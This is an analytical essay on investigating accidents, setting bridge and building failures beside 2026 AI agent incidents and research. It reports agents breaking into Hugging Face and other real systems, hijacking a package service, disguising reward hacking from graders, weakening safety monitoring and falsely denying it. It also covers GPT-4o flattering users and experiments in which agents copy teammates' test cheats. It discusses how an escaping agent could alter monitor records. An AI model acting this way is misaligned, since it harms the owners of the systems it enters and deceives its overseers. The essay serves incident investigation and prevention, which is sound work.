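Press reports often call these agents "rogue". The word suggests that the agents caused the incident and that the company was another victim. This arguably hides a series of management decisions.

OpenAI chose a test with tasks that might be impossible, gave some agents far larger reasoning budgets than its customers get, and connected the agents to a shared service. It turned off safeguards it uses for public models and did not extend its monitoring to these tests. In June it let a run continue after finding the message board, and in July it restarted testing two days after finding that agents had taken control of the package service. OpenAI later measured the effect of some of these choices and found that using the instructions and surrounding software from the public version of ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to break into systems during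 the test by a factor of more than 100.

The Health and Safety Executive's view that root causes are almost inevitably failures of management fits this case well. Saying that the agent went rogue explains the incident no better than blaming the steel would explain the collapse of the Quebec Bridge.

Unlike steel, however, these agents read their instructions. Many recognised that they were breaking the rules and continued, while a few in the same conditions refused. OpenAI also had a reason to remove some safeguards, since it wanted to measure the most its models could do before deciding what protection they needed. Other developers need to know that training can produce agents that behave this way when someone leaves a gap in the safeguards, and an explanation that covered only the managers would miss this.

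A full investigation would examine both the agents and OpenAI's safeguards and response. The terms of the METR and Redwood inquiry excluded the safeguards and response, so even an excellent report was bound to focus on what the agents did. If the Quebec Bridge commission had been allowed to study only the steel, it would have found that the lower chords were too weak, but it would have found nothing about Cooper's unchecked authority.

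### Anthropic's tests and OpenAI's other cases

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed four incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during security tests. It examined them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). The instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

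The configuration error was the immediate cause, but Anthropic also judged the models' behaviour misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. This finding is more useful than identifying the error alone, since correcting one connection protects only one test. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, whereas OpenAI's agents had worked hard to disguise their cheating from the scorer. However, Anthropic was judging its own models, and the four cases exclude a separate one that British government testers reported.

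Meta and Google have confirmed that their models also entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September. With four developers affected, the hazard is clearly not limited to one product, which satisfies, at least in principle, the first part of the five-part test for a general rule. However, the incidents did not all begin the same way. OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed environment, while Anthropic's had an open connection.

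OpenAI also publishes cases of misbehaviour by its agents, under its own disclosure deadlines. It had published 19 by 16 October, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. In one case, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September, Information Age reported in November. Self-imposed deadlines may be better than none, but they did not ensure that the Australian government was told promptly.

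On 20 October OpenAI described two more recent cases. Agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied having done so. According to ABC News, OpenAI suggested that this might be a harmless excess of persistence but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation. Accident investigators sometimes have to admit the same. The NTSB could not at first explain the Silver Bridge collapse, but it kept investigating until it found the cause. Whether anyone finds the cause of the two agent cases depends on how long OpenAI chooses to investigate them.

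### Compared with a statutory investigation

The METR and Redwood inquiry was closer to an accident investigation than the companies' self-reports were, but it still differed from one at almost every stage.

| Feature | NTSB investigation | METR and Redwood at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to investigate | The NTSB decides, or the law requires it | OpenAI invited the researchers |
| Scope | The NTSB sets it, and may examine regulators too | OpenAI set the dates and agreed the questions; its safeguards and response were excluded |
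| Evidence | Investigators can enter the site, test wreckage and issue subpoenas | The researchers could ask for data, but had no access to the main model |
| The company's role | It helps to establish facts and may propose a cause, but takes no part in the analysis | It supplied the data and commented on drafts of the whole report |
| Publication | The NTSB publishes its report and a public file of evidence | OpenAI could remove non-public information and limited quotations |
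| Cause | The board votes on a probable cause in public | The researchers answered seven questions, none of them about training |
| Recommendations | The NTSB addresses them to named bodies | OpenAI's planned repairs were out of scope |

In Anthropic's assessment and OpenAI's published cases, the developer filled every role in the table, from deciding to investigate to choosing what to publish.

METR and Redwood published their voluntary inquiry about six weeks after the attack ended, while the NTSB took some 15 months to report on the I-35W bridge. They also had a written record of the agents' reasoning as they acted, which has no equivalent in a bridge collapse. With more time, investigators could use that record to test OpenAI's theory that training had rewarded the behaviour, but they would also need access to the research model and its training data. OpenAI did not provide access to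 either.

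## Experiments that establish a cause

Investigators can propose a cause from wreckage or computer logs, but it remains a hypothesis until someone tests it. Two hypotheses often fit much of the same evidence, as OpenAI's and METR's explanations of the Hugging Face attack do. An experiment can distinguish between them by changing a suspected cause, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the failure still happens.

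Experiments also supply numbers that a rule needs and wreckage cannot provide, such as how far a sound joint should bend.

### Tacoma Narrows and self-excited motion

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened in July 1940. Its main span was 2,800 feet long, and the solid steel girders that stiffened its narrow deck were only 8 feet deep. The deck had bounced in the wind since builders hung it. Frederick Farquharson, an engineer at the University of Washington, tested models to find a way to reduce the motion.

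On the morning of 7 November, Farquharson was filming at the bridge in a wind of about 40 miles an hour. The deck was rising and falling 38 times a minute, then began twisting at 12 cycles a minute. The roadway tilted 45 degrees to one side and then the other. About an hour later most of the main span fell into the water, according to STRUCTURE magazine (2022).

In March 1941, a federal board of three engineers reported in *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* (Ammann, von Karman and Woodruff, 1941) that the bridge could safely resist all the steady forces that designers usually considered, including wind. The bridge failed because it was extraordinarily flexible and absorbed little of the energy of its own motion. The twisting probably began when a band on the north cable slipped.

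The board was less certain how a moderate wind had moved the deck so much. It thought turbulence had probably caused the vertical motion, and found "no convincing evidence" that aerodynamic instability had. It observed that once twisting began in a higher wind, it tended to grow. The board recommended more experiments. The state transport department's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history* (WSDOT) treats the board's findings as only a partial answer. Gusts arrive irregularly, so turbulence alone cannot easily explain a deck that twisted in a steady rhythm for an hour.

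Another popular explanation is resonance, which happens when an outside force pushes at a structure's natural frequency, as a parent pushes a swing. A steady wind can push rhythmically because it sheds whirls of air, called vortices, from the top and bottom of a blunt object in turn. Their frequency is:

f = S × U / D

U is the wind speed, D is the depth of the object, and S is a number that engineers measure for each shape, about 0.11 for the Tacoma deck. A wind of 42 miles an hour is 18.8 metres per second, and the girders were 2.4 metres deep. The vortices therefore formed about 0.86 times a second, or 52 times a minute. The deck was twisting only 12 times a minute, so the vortices formed too often to drive the twisting by resonance.

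Self-excited motion needs no outside rhythm. As the deck twists, it changes the flow of air around it, and the changed flow pushes the deck further in the direction it is already turning. A simplified equation for the twist is:

I θ″ + (c − a) θ′ + k θ = 0

θ is the angle of twist, θ′ its speed and θ″ its acceleration. I is the deck's rotational inertia, k its stiffness, and c its damping, the internal friction that makes free movement die away. The term a is the push from the air, which increases with wind speed. Any twist fades while a is smaller than c, but once a exceeds c, even a tiny twist grows until something breaks, which engineers call torsional flutter.

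If friction removes 3 per cent of the twist in each cycle and the wind adds 5 per cent, the twist grows by 2 per cent a cycle. At 12 cycles a minute, it doubles in about three minutes. In a weaker wind that adds only 2 per cent, the twist dies out.

Engineers could not work out a from a drawing, so they measured it. In a wind tunnel, they hang a short, stiff slice of model deck on springs, give it a small push and raise the wind speed until the movement stops fading. To apply the result to a real bridge, they match a ratio called the reduced velocity:

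U / (f × B)

B is the width of the deck and f is now the frequency at which it twists. The Tacoma deck was about 12 metres wide and twisted 0.2 times a second, so in a wind of 18.8 metres per second the ratio was about 7.8. A model 0.6 metres wide that twists twice a second reaches the same ratio at 9.4 metres per second.

Farquharson finished a first set of model tests days before the collapse. He suggested cutting holes in the girders or adding fairings, which are curved panels that smooth the flow of air. The board later found the evidence inconclusive on whether fairings would have reduced the vertical motion that everyone had noticed. It also found some signs that they would have worsened the twisting, which nobody had seen when Farquharson made his suggestion.

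A federal advisory board then coordinated research on the aerodynamic stability of suspension bridges. Archives West's *Advisory Board on the Investigation of Suspension Bridges reports* lists Farquharson and the three people who wrote the 1941 report as members of the board. The replacement bridge opened in October 1950 with open trusses 33 feet deep, a wider deck, and gratings in the roadway that let wind through.

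Wind tunnel tests have since become normal for long suspension and cable-stayed bridges. The designer has to show that flutter would begin only at a wind speed comfortably above the strongest expected at the site. This rule is general in the sense used here, because it covers a hazard that any flexible deck may face and has a pass mark that engineers can check before construction. It also does not depend on a complete theory. Engineers argued for decades about exactly what happened at Tacoma, as STRUCTURE magazine notes, but they could still test new decks.

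### Northridge and the joints that cracked

A moment frame is a steel skeleton whose rigid joints keep the beams and columns square when an earthquake pushes the building sideways. Engineers expected the beams to absorb a severe earthquake's energy by bending permanently near the joints, so codes let them design the frame with a fraction of the strength it would need to avoid damage. The frame's safety depended on joints that would bend a long way without breaking.

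After the Northridge earthquake struck Los Angeles on 17 January 1994, inspectors found cracked joints in steel buildings of one to 26 storeys, some 30 years old and others still under construction. Most cracks began at the weld between the bottom of a beam and the column, and some ran right through the side of the column. None of these buildings collapsed, and many showed no outward sign of damage, so inspectors had to strip off finishes and fireproofing to find the cracks. They later found similar damage from earthquakes in 1989 and 1992, so earlier near misses had gone unnoticed.

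The joints met the Uniform Building Code, then in force across the western United States. The code had prescribed this type of joint since 1985, according to the SAC Joint Venture's *Recommended Seismic Design Criteria for New Steel Moment-Frame Buildings* (June 2000). Engineers had believed that the joint could bend permanently by at least 0.02 radian, a little over one degree, but some joints had cracked before they bent permanently at all.

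SAC was a partnership of California's structural engineers, the non-profit Applied Technology Council and a group of eight universities. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) paid for most of its work, and California contributed 10 per cent of the cost of the first phase. In early 1995 SAC tested full-size copies of the old joint, along with repaired and redesigned versions, and issued interim guidelines that August. The second phase included more than 120 full-scale tests. According to AISC (2014), the whole programme took five years and included hundreds of laboratory tests and thousands of computer analyses of frames.

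In a typical test, engineers fix a full-size column in a rig and attach a beam to it. A hydraulic ram pushes the end of the beam back and forth, a little further every few cycles, while instruments record the force and the angle. Investigators can repeat the test, changing only the weld metal or only the shape.

This mattered because several explanations were plausible. The welds were brittle, and some had flaws from bad workmanship. But the shape of the joint also concentrated stress next to the weld, where the surrounding steel was too confined to stretch, and the steel's strength varied widely. Better welding alone did not solve the problem. In SAC's tests, the conventional joint with tougher weld metal and better welding reached a permanent rotation of only about 0.015 radian on average. The welds were therefore only part of the cause, and the joint also needed a different shape.

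One successful redesign deliberately weakens the beam. The builder trims its edges a short distance from the column so that the steel bends there and the weld carries less stress.

The American standard for steel buildings in earthquake zones now gives the designer of a special moment frame, the type meant to bend the most, two options. One is to use a prequalified joint, which a committee has approved on the basis of earlier tests, within stated limits on the size of the members. The other is to test at least two specimens for the project. In either case the joint must reach 0.04 radian and still hold at least 80 per cent of the beam's full bending strength. A radian measures an angle as one length divided by another, so for a storey 4 metres high:

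sideways movement = 0.04 × 4,000 mm = 160 mm

The joint must still carry load when the top of the storey has moved 160 millimetres sideways relative to the floor below. Roughly the first 40 millimetres is elastic, so the frame would spring back. The remaining 120 millimetres corresponds to a permanent rotation of about 0.03 radian, twice the rotation that the old joint shape reached with better welds.

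SAC could not make any of this compulsory. Its criteria were a resource for the committees that write codes, and AISC published its first standard for prequalified joints in 2005, eleven years after the earthquake. SAC also wrote criteria for evaluating and upgrading existing buildings, but most owners did not have to use them. The rule for new buildings does well on the first four parts of the five-part test but, like many building rules, does little about existing buildings.

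Before 1994, laboratories had tested the old joint mostly with lighter beams than builders later used. Those tests correctly showed how small joints behaved, but engineers wrongly applied the results to larger ones. Prequalified joints now have size limits to prevent this mistake.

### Listing the possible causes of an AI incident

Investigators need a list of possible causes before they run an experiment. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts an aviation method that traces an accident from a pilot's error back to the airline's management. The paper sorts the possible causes of an agent's failure into three groups.

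- System factors are features of the agent that stay the same from one use to the next. They include its training data, the feedback and learning methods that shaped it, its standing instructions from the developer, and the software that connects the model to its tools.
- Contextual factors are the conditions of a particular use, such as an ambiguous task, excessive permissions, a faulty tool or a web page with misleading content.
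- Cognitive errors are failures in what the agent observed, understood, decided or did. They come last in the chain, and the other two groups help to explain them.

The Hugging Face attack fits this scheme fairly well. Training that rewarded forbidden shortcuts would be a system factor, the impossible tasks and the shared package service were contextual factors, and each agent's decision to break an explicit rule was a cognitive error. Ezell and colleagues accept that the groups can overlap, because they aim to find something that somebody can correct.

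They also say that the framework produces hypotheses, not findings. To test these hypotheses, investigators need the agent's activity logs, documents about the system and access to it, and information about its tools. Sidhu and colleagues would add organisational records that show, for example, who approved a change and how staff passed on a warning. Without these records, an investigator can describe what an agent did but can't explain why its developer let it continue.

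Engineers in other industries use more formal methods. A fault tree starts with the unwanted event and works backwards. An "and" gate joins conditions that must all occur, and an "or" gate joins conditions of which any one is enough. Suppose that an agent tries to leave its test environment in one run out of 10, the environment has a gap in one run out of 20, and the monitor misses one escape in five. If these conditions are independent, the chance of an undetected escape is:

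0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.001

The estimate of one run in 1,000 assumes that the conditions are independent. They are not independent when an agent is trying to leave, because it will also search for gaps and may alter the records that the monitor reads. The true risk could then be many times higher. Fault trees work best for parts that fail independently.

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even if every component works as designed. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes four stages. Analysts first list the losses they want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them, then map who or what controls each process. For each control action, they ask how it could be unsafe, for example because it is missing, wrong, badly timed or too short. Finally, they work out what could cause each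 unsafe action. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI decided to let a suspicious run continue and to restart testing. A search for broken parts could easily miss these decisions, but analysts using STPA look for this kind of error.

### The tests METR wants to run

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted its role in the attack, METR published a proposal for how outside researchers could investigate such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists METR's questions. Some concern the behaviour itself, such as which models took part, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning changed, whether they deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. Others concern the root cause, such as whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it appeared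 suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would remove the cause.

Answering them would require complete transcripts, interviews with staff and three kinds of test.

The simplest is to rerun the models involved in similar situations. A single rerun proves little, because a model's output varies from one attempt to the next. If a behaviour occurs with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is:

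1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A behaviour that occurs in 1 per cent of runs has a 63 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 100 runs and a 95 per cent chance in about 300. When researchers can reproduce the behaviour, they can change one condition at a time, such as by removing the impossible tasks, and see whether the rate falls.

Researchers could also search the training records with a classifier, here an AI model told what to look for. It would count how often agents had behaved in the same way and been rewarded for it. A high count would make it more likely that training caused the behaviour, but would not prove it, since the behaviour may have been common in training because the model already tended towards it.

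Ablation comes closer to proving a cause. The developer retrains the model without the suspect data and compares the two versions on the same tasks. If the behaviour largely disappears, that data was probably a cause. If it persists, investigators should look elsewhere. Because training involves chance, a single retrained model may differ from the original for unrelated reasons, so a careful study would need several. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

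Tests like these could settle some of the arguments about the 2026 incidents. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports one view that people placed hacking agents in permissive environments and the agents did as they were asked. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research company Apollo Research, points out that similar behaviour has appeared at several developers, which suggests it may be hard to remove. If the permissive environment is the main cause, stricter conditions should end the behaviour. OpenAI found that the instructions and software from public ChatGPT could sharply reduce break-ins without eliminating them. This partly supports the first view, although OpenAI measured the effect on its own models.

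Such tests are worth running before accepting the more alarming explanations. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, argues that a harmful action alone does not show that a model acted against its developer's intentions. It also observes that when researchers have looked more closely at worrying behaviour, they have mostly found benign explanations.

### A cause that OpenAI did not isolate

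OpenAI's best-known account of a training failure is about GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. An update that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025 made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an "early assessment" of the cause. OpenAI trains a model to give answers that score higher on several reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

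For example, suppose an honest answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.5 in users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 on the main signal and 0.9 in users' ratings.

| Weight on main signal | Weight on user ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

Training still favours honesty at weights of 0.7 and 0.3, but at equal weights it favours flattery, even though nobody has added a specific reward for flattery.

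OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the company did not report an experiment that confirms it. Restoring the old model showed that something in the update was responsible, but not which part. OpenAI named changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data, among others. To separate the effects of just these three, it would have to train a model with every combination of them, or 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions, and each further change would double the number. Ezell and colleagues cite the episode as one whose cause was not obvious even to the developer.

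OpenAI has better evidence for why it missed the problem than for what caused it. None of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the automated tests looked good and the users who tried the model liked it, so OpenAI released it. It then promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about behaviour block a release. These fixes make sense whichever change caused the flattery, and they would help OpenAI catch the next sycophantic model. But other developers still could not tell how much weight on user ratings is too much.

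### Cheating that spreads between agents

After the 2026 incidents, many people suspected that agents had picked up bad behaviour from one another. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* says it was not yet clear how strong this effect was. The agents that found OpenAI's message board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so the logs alone could not separate the board's influence on agents from its tendency to attract ones that were already misbehaving.

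An experimenter can separate the two by deciding which agents see a cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, did this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six commercial models. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid preregistered the experiments by recording the design, sample size and predictions before collecting results.

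Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade agents to get around the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Agents could act honestly, by submitting correct code that failed or by reporting the fault, or they could cheat by writing code to pass the faulty test, for example by returning the wrong answer the test required. In the team experiments, agents could also read a record of their teammates' code, usually labelled accepted or rejected.

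| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

All these figures come from one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. They come from several experiments, so the overall pattern matters more than the exact gaps between the rows.

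Some agents cheated without seeing an example. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33 per cent of agents in teams cheated, far more than when agents worked alone. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence, which told teams that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 lone agents shown that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents shown an empty record without it. Investigators want this kind of result because it replaces a vague suspicion about teams with a specific line of text that a developer can remove.

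Vaid suggests that agents treat the label "accepted" as permission, and the large effect of changing only the label supports this. But many agents also copied cheats that the record labelled as rejected, so the example probably taught them a method as well. Every honest solution failed the faulty test, and the cheat was the only code the agents could see that passed it.

The effect was weaker in later work. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then faced a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for agents whose first record was empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were closer, at 39 and 32 per cent. Exposure did not alter the models, so most of its influence seems to have ended with the conversation.

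Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, and the rest 2 per cent. This comparison is less conclusive than the experiments with labels, because Vaid controlled only where the first cheater was placed, not which agents cheated afterwards. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread evidently depends a good deal on the task.

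Warnings reduced cheating if they came early enough. After an honest agent pointed out the faulty test in the team's chat, 20 per cent of agents still cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82 per cent when the record had already accepted it. Vaid recommends that systems accept work only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before the work is accepted. A developer could check both before deploying a team of agents.

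The biggest limit on these findings is that about 80 per cent of the agents used one model, gpt-5.6-luna. Among the other models, one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 per cent in gpt-4.1, an older OpenAI model, and from 17 to 58 per cent in gpt-5.6-terra. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. The experiments were also limited to programming problems with a single faulty test, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat.

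### What outside researchers cannot yet test

Vaid could run these experiments without a developer's help because the experiments varied only the conditions around a finished model. Ezell and colleagues distinguish such contextual factors from system factors, such as training data and reward signals. Outsiders can test contextual factors through the same paid service as any customer, but they need access from the developer to test most system factors.

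SAC's engineers could cut damaged joints out of buildings, buy similar steel and weld new copies, but nobody outside OpenAI can copy the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face. In their METR and Redwood inquiry, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) drew nearly all their evidence from seven days in July and did not cover the earlier incidents in training, where the root cause may lie.

Repeating an experiment is also harder when a company controls the model being tested. Vaid fixed the version and settings of each OpenAI model and plans to release the code and data, but other researchers can repeat the work exactly only while OpenAI continues to offer those versions. Anyone can download and keep an open model, and can also measure its internal activity, which a paid service does not allow. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, Vaid measured activity linked to being told that cheating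 was allowed. On a scale from 0 to 1, it averaged 0.49 when the model saw a cheat labeled as accepted and 0.35 when the cheat had no label. The margins of error overlap, so this only weakly supports the idea that the label works as permission.

Cost affects which experiments get run. FEMA paid for most of SAC's research, so no single builder had to fund tests that would benefit its competitors. A university researcher can afford Vaid's method, but not retraining a large model eight times. OpenAI would have had to pay for that retraining to explain a version of GPT-4o it had already withdrawn, and other developers would have benefited most.

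It is also unclear how far a cause found in one AI model applies to others. Engineers can use the reduced velocity to transfer a result from a 60-centimetre scale model to a 12-metre deck, but AI researchers have no comparable ratio for applying a result from a small model to a large one. They also cannot assume that a result for one model holds for the same developer's other models. Vaid notes that another 2026 study found an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, copying teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

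After Northridge, engineers dealt with this problem by testing each type of joint and approving it only for the sizes they had tested. A regulator could likewise require developers to run an experiment like Vaid's on every new model, but it would still have to choose a pass mark. SAC's computer analyses estimated how far steel frames sway in earthquakes, which gave engineers a basis for judging how far a joint must bend. Nobody has yet made a similar estimate of how much cheating in a test corresponds to a serious risk of harm in use.

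## Records of many failures and near misses

An experiment can establish why one joint cracked or one model cheated, but finding out how often joints crack or models cheat in ordinary use requires collecting cases. A collection can also show which causes recur, and it can give early warning because minor failures usually outnumber disasters.

Suppose that 1,000 buildings share a weak connection. In any one year, each has a 1 in 100 chance of developing a visible crack and a 1 in 10,000 chance of collapsing:

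cracks per year = 1,000 × 0.01 = 10

collapses per year = 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.1

Investigators who study only collapses would wait ten years, on average, for their first case. A scheme that received reports of just one crack in five would have about 20 by then. The owner of any one building would see a single crack and have no reason to suspect a pattern.

### Surveys of structural failures

In 1976 Miroslav Matousek and Jörg Schneider of ETH Zurich published a survey of about 800 cases of damage to structures. Peraza reproduces their breakdown of 295 cases in which engineers were at fault.

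| Type of error | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Insufficient knowledge | 36% |
| Underestimating an influence, such as a load | 16% |
| Ignorance, carelessness or negligence | 14% |
| Forgetfulness or mistakes | 13% |
| Relying on others without enough checking | 9% |
| A situation that nobody could have known about | 7% |
| Other, including unclear responsibilities | 5% |

Only 7 per cent of these cases, or about 21, involved a danger unknown to the whole profession. In nearly all the others, the engineer made a mistake or lacked knowledge that other engineers had. The Hyatt Regency walkways are therefore a more typical failure than the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, and better checking would probably prevent more damage than new research would. But the survey counts cases, not deaths, and an unknown danger can threaten every structure of the same type at once.

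The percentages also depend on how the researchers classified each case. In the Hyatt collapse, the engineer and the steel company each thought the other had designed the connection. One reader might classify this as relying on others, which accounts for 9 per cent of the cases, while another might classify it as unclear responsibilities, which account for about 1 per cent. The choice affects whether the case seems to call for more checking or clearer contracts.

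In *Analysis of Recent Bridge Failures in the United States* (2003), Kumalasari Wardhana and Fabian Hadipriono studied 503 failures between 1989 and 2000 and grouped them mainly by the event that brought the bridge down. Floods and scour accounted for about 53 per cent, and overloading and collisions for about 20 per cent. The bridges were 52.5 years old on average.

A survey like this can yield a rate if the number of bridges in use is also known. The United States has roughly 600,000 public road bridges:

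503 failures / 12 years ≈ 42 failures a year

42 / 600,000 ≈ 1 in 14,000 a year

This is a rough average that hides large differences between bridges, and it is too low if the survey missed some failures. One bad year can also distort the breakdown of causes. The 1993 Midwestern floods fell within the survey period and increased the share of failures due to water.

The two surveys can't be combined because they classify causes differently. If a flood undermines a bridge because its designer underestimated scour, Wardhana and Hadipriono would record the cause as a flood, while Matousek and Schneider would record it as an engineer's error. A highway department deciding which bridges to inspect after heavy rain needs the first classification, and a firm deciding how to train its staff needs the second.

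### Major bridge failures thirty years apart

Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker noted in *Structural Accidents and Their Causes* (1977) that major bridge failures had occurred about thirty years apart.

| Year | Bridge | Type | Years since the previous failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1847 | Dee, Chester | Cast-iron girders reinforced with wrought iron | – |
| 1879 | Tay, Dundee | Iron trusses on tall piers | 32 |
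| 1907 | Quebec | Steel cantilever | 28 |
| 1940 | Tacoma Narrows | Suspension | 33 |
| 1970 | Milford Haven, Wales, and West Gate, Melbourne | Steel box girders | 30 |

The average gap is just under 31 years. The usual explanation is that the engineers who introduce a new type of bridge understand its weaknesses and design cautiously. Their successors see only that it works, so they make it longer or lighter, until some effect that was negligible in the early versions destroys a bridge. Thirty years is roughly how long one generation of engineers takes to replace another.

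The engineer and historian Henry Petroski later extended the pattern and expected another major failure around 2000. In June that year, London's Millennium Bridge swayed so much under its first crowds that its owners closed it after two days. The bridge did not collapse, so the prediction was right only under a looser definition of failure.

Four gaps are a very small sample, and the researchers chose the bridges knowing when they had fallen. The gaps between all the bridge disasters described in detail above, from the Tay to the Key Bridge in 2024, are 28, 33, 27, 13, 3, 4, 20 and 17 years. The pattern's defenders could fairly reply that it concerns only new types of bridge whose designs engineers had pushed too far, which excludes a ship collision or a rusty hanger. But someone still has to decide which failures qualify, and a flexible definition makes it easier to find a regular interval.

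The explanation for the collapses is more convincing than the interval between them. At Quebec, Cooper lengthened the span without recalculating the weight, and the designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge made its deck unusually slender. Individual inquiries established both facts, and we could learn just as much from them if the two collapses had been ten years apart.

### Confidential reports and the Maryland database

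Surveys of collapses miss the mistakes that somebody catches in time. In Britain, engineers can report these to Collaborative Reporting for Safer Structures (CROSS-UK), which has collected safety concerns for 20 years.

Reporters give CROSS their names so that its staff can ask questions. The staff then remove anything that would identify a person, firm or project. A panel of experienced engineers comments on the report, and CROSS publishes the report with their comments. An engineer can therefore describe a mistake without exposing a client or employer, which removes part of the reason firms keep such mistakes to themselves.

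The Institution of Civil Engineers' *20 safety lessons from 20 years of CROSS-UK* (2026) groups examples under five themes: connections, overreliance on computers, lack of expertise, hidden decay and fire. Several are near misses. In 2016 a building control officer noticed the same calculation error recurring in designs and traced it to a flaw in the design software. In 2017 drawings generated from a computer model omitted several columns of an eight-storey building, and nobody noticed before construction. In another case, a historic church faced possible demolition because of cracks blamed on its bells. The local community called in a structural specialist, who found that the bells were probably not responsible.

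The software report best shows why a shared record helps. A firm that finds the error can correct its own building, but other firms may be using the same program. Similarly, many companies build products on the same AI model, so a fault that one company finds may affect all the others.

The best-known warning from this system was about reinforced autoclaved aerated concrete (RAAC), a lightweight material full of air bubbles that builders used for roof planks. Part of a school roof made of it collapsed in Kent in 2018, on a weekend, when the building was empty. In May 2019 the committee that had set up CROSS issued an alert advising owners to find such planks and consider replacing the older ones. The Department for Education later published guidance on identifying and managing RAAC. In August 2023, after more planks had failed, it told more than 100 schools and colleges in England to close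 the affected areas. The department and the Local Government Association had already circulated a warning in December 2018, so the alert does not deserve all the credit. But owners learned of the hazard from a collapse that hurt nobody, and the advice covered existing buildings, which many design codes neglect.

CROSS cannot measure how common a problem is, because engineers decide what to report. Five of the institution's 20 examples concern decay and two concern computers, but these counts reflect what its editors selected. CROSS also has no power to make anyone act on a report.

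An American attempt to build a larger record had less success. In 1982 the University of Maryland opened the Architecture and Engineering Performance Information Center to collect data on failures of all kinds, from leaking roofs to collapses, but the center struggled to obtain cases. Insurers and lawyers held the most detailed accounts, and parties who settled a claim often agreed to keep the evidence secret. An engineer who sent a file to the university risked helping the other side in a lawsuit and gained little. A CROSS reporter can describe a problem in a few paragraphs without handing over the project's files, but other researchers cannot check the account against the original documents.

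### Three databases of AI incidents

The three best-known public collections of AI incidents use different definitions. Sidhu and colleagues compared the wording.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | AIAAIC repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | An alleged harm, or near harm, in which an AI system is implicated | An event in which AI leads to actual harm; a credible risk of harm is a separate category, called a hazard | A sudden event that becomes public and causes or may cause harm |
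| Main sources | Press, academic and official accounts | News outlets worldwide | Public sources and submissions |
| Who classifies | Human editors | Software | Human editors |
| Size | 815 incidents in mid-2025 | Thousands of entries | More than 1,000 entries |

The AI Incident Database is a project of academic, industrial and non-profit organisations. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI incident monitor. AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) is an independent project.

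The same event would count differently under these definitions. If an AI agent reaches a hospital's network and someone stops it before it does damage, the AI Incident Database could list this as a near harm. The OECD would probably call it a hazard. AIAAIC could include it only if it became public.

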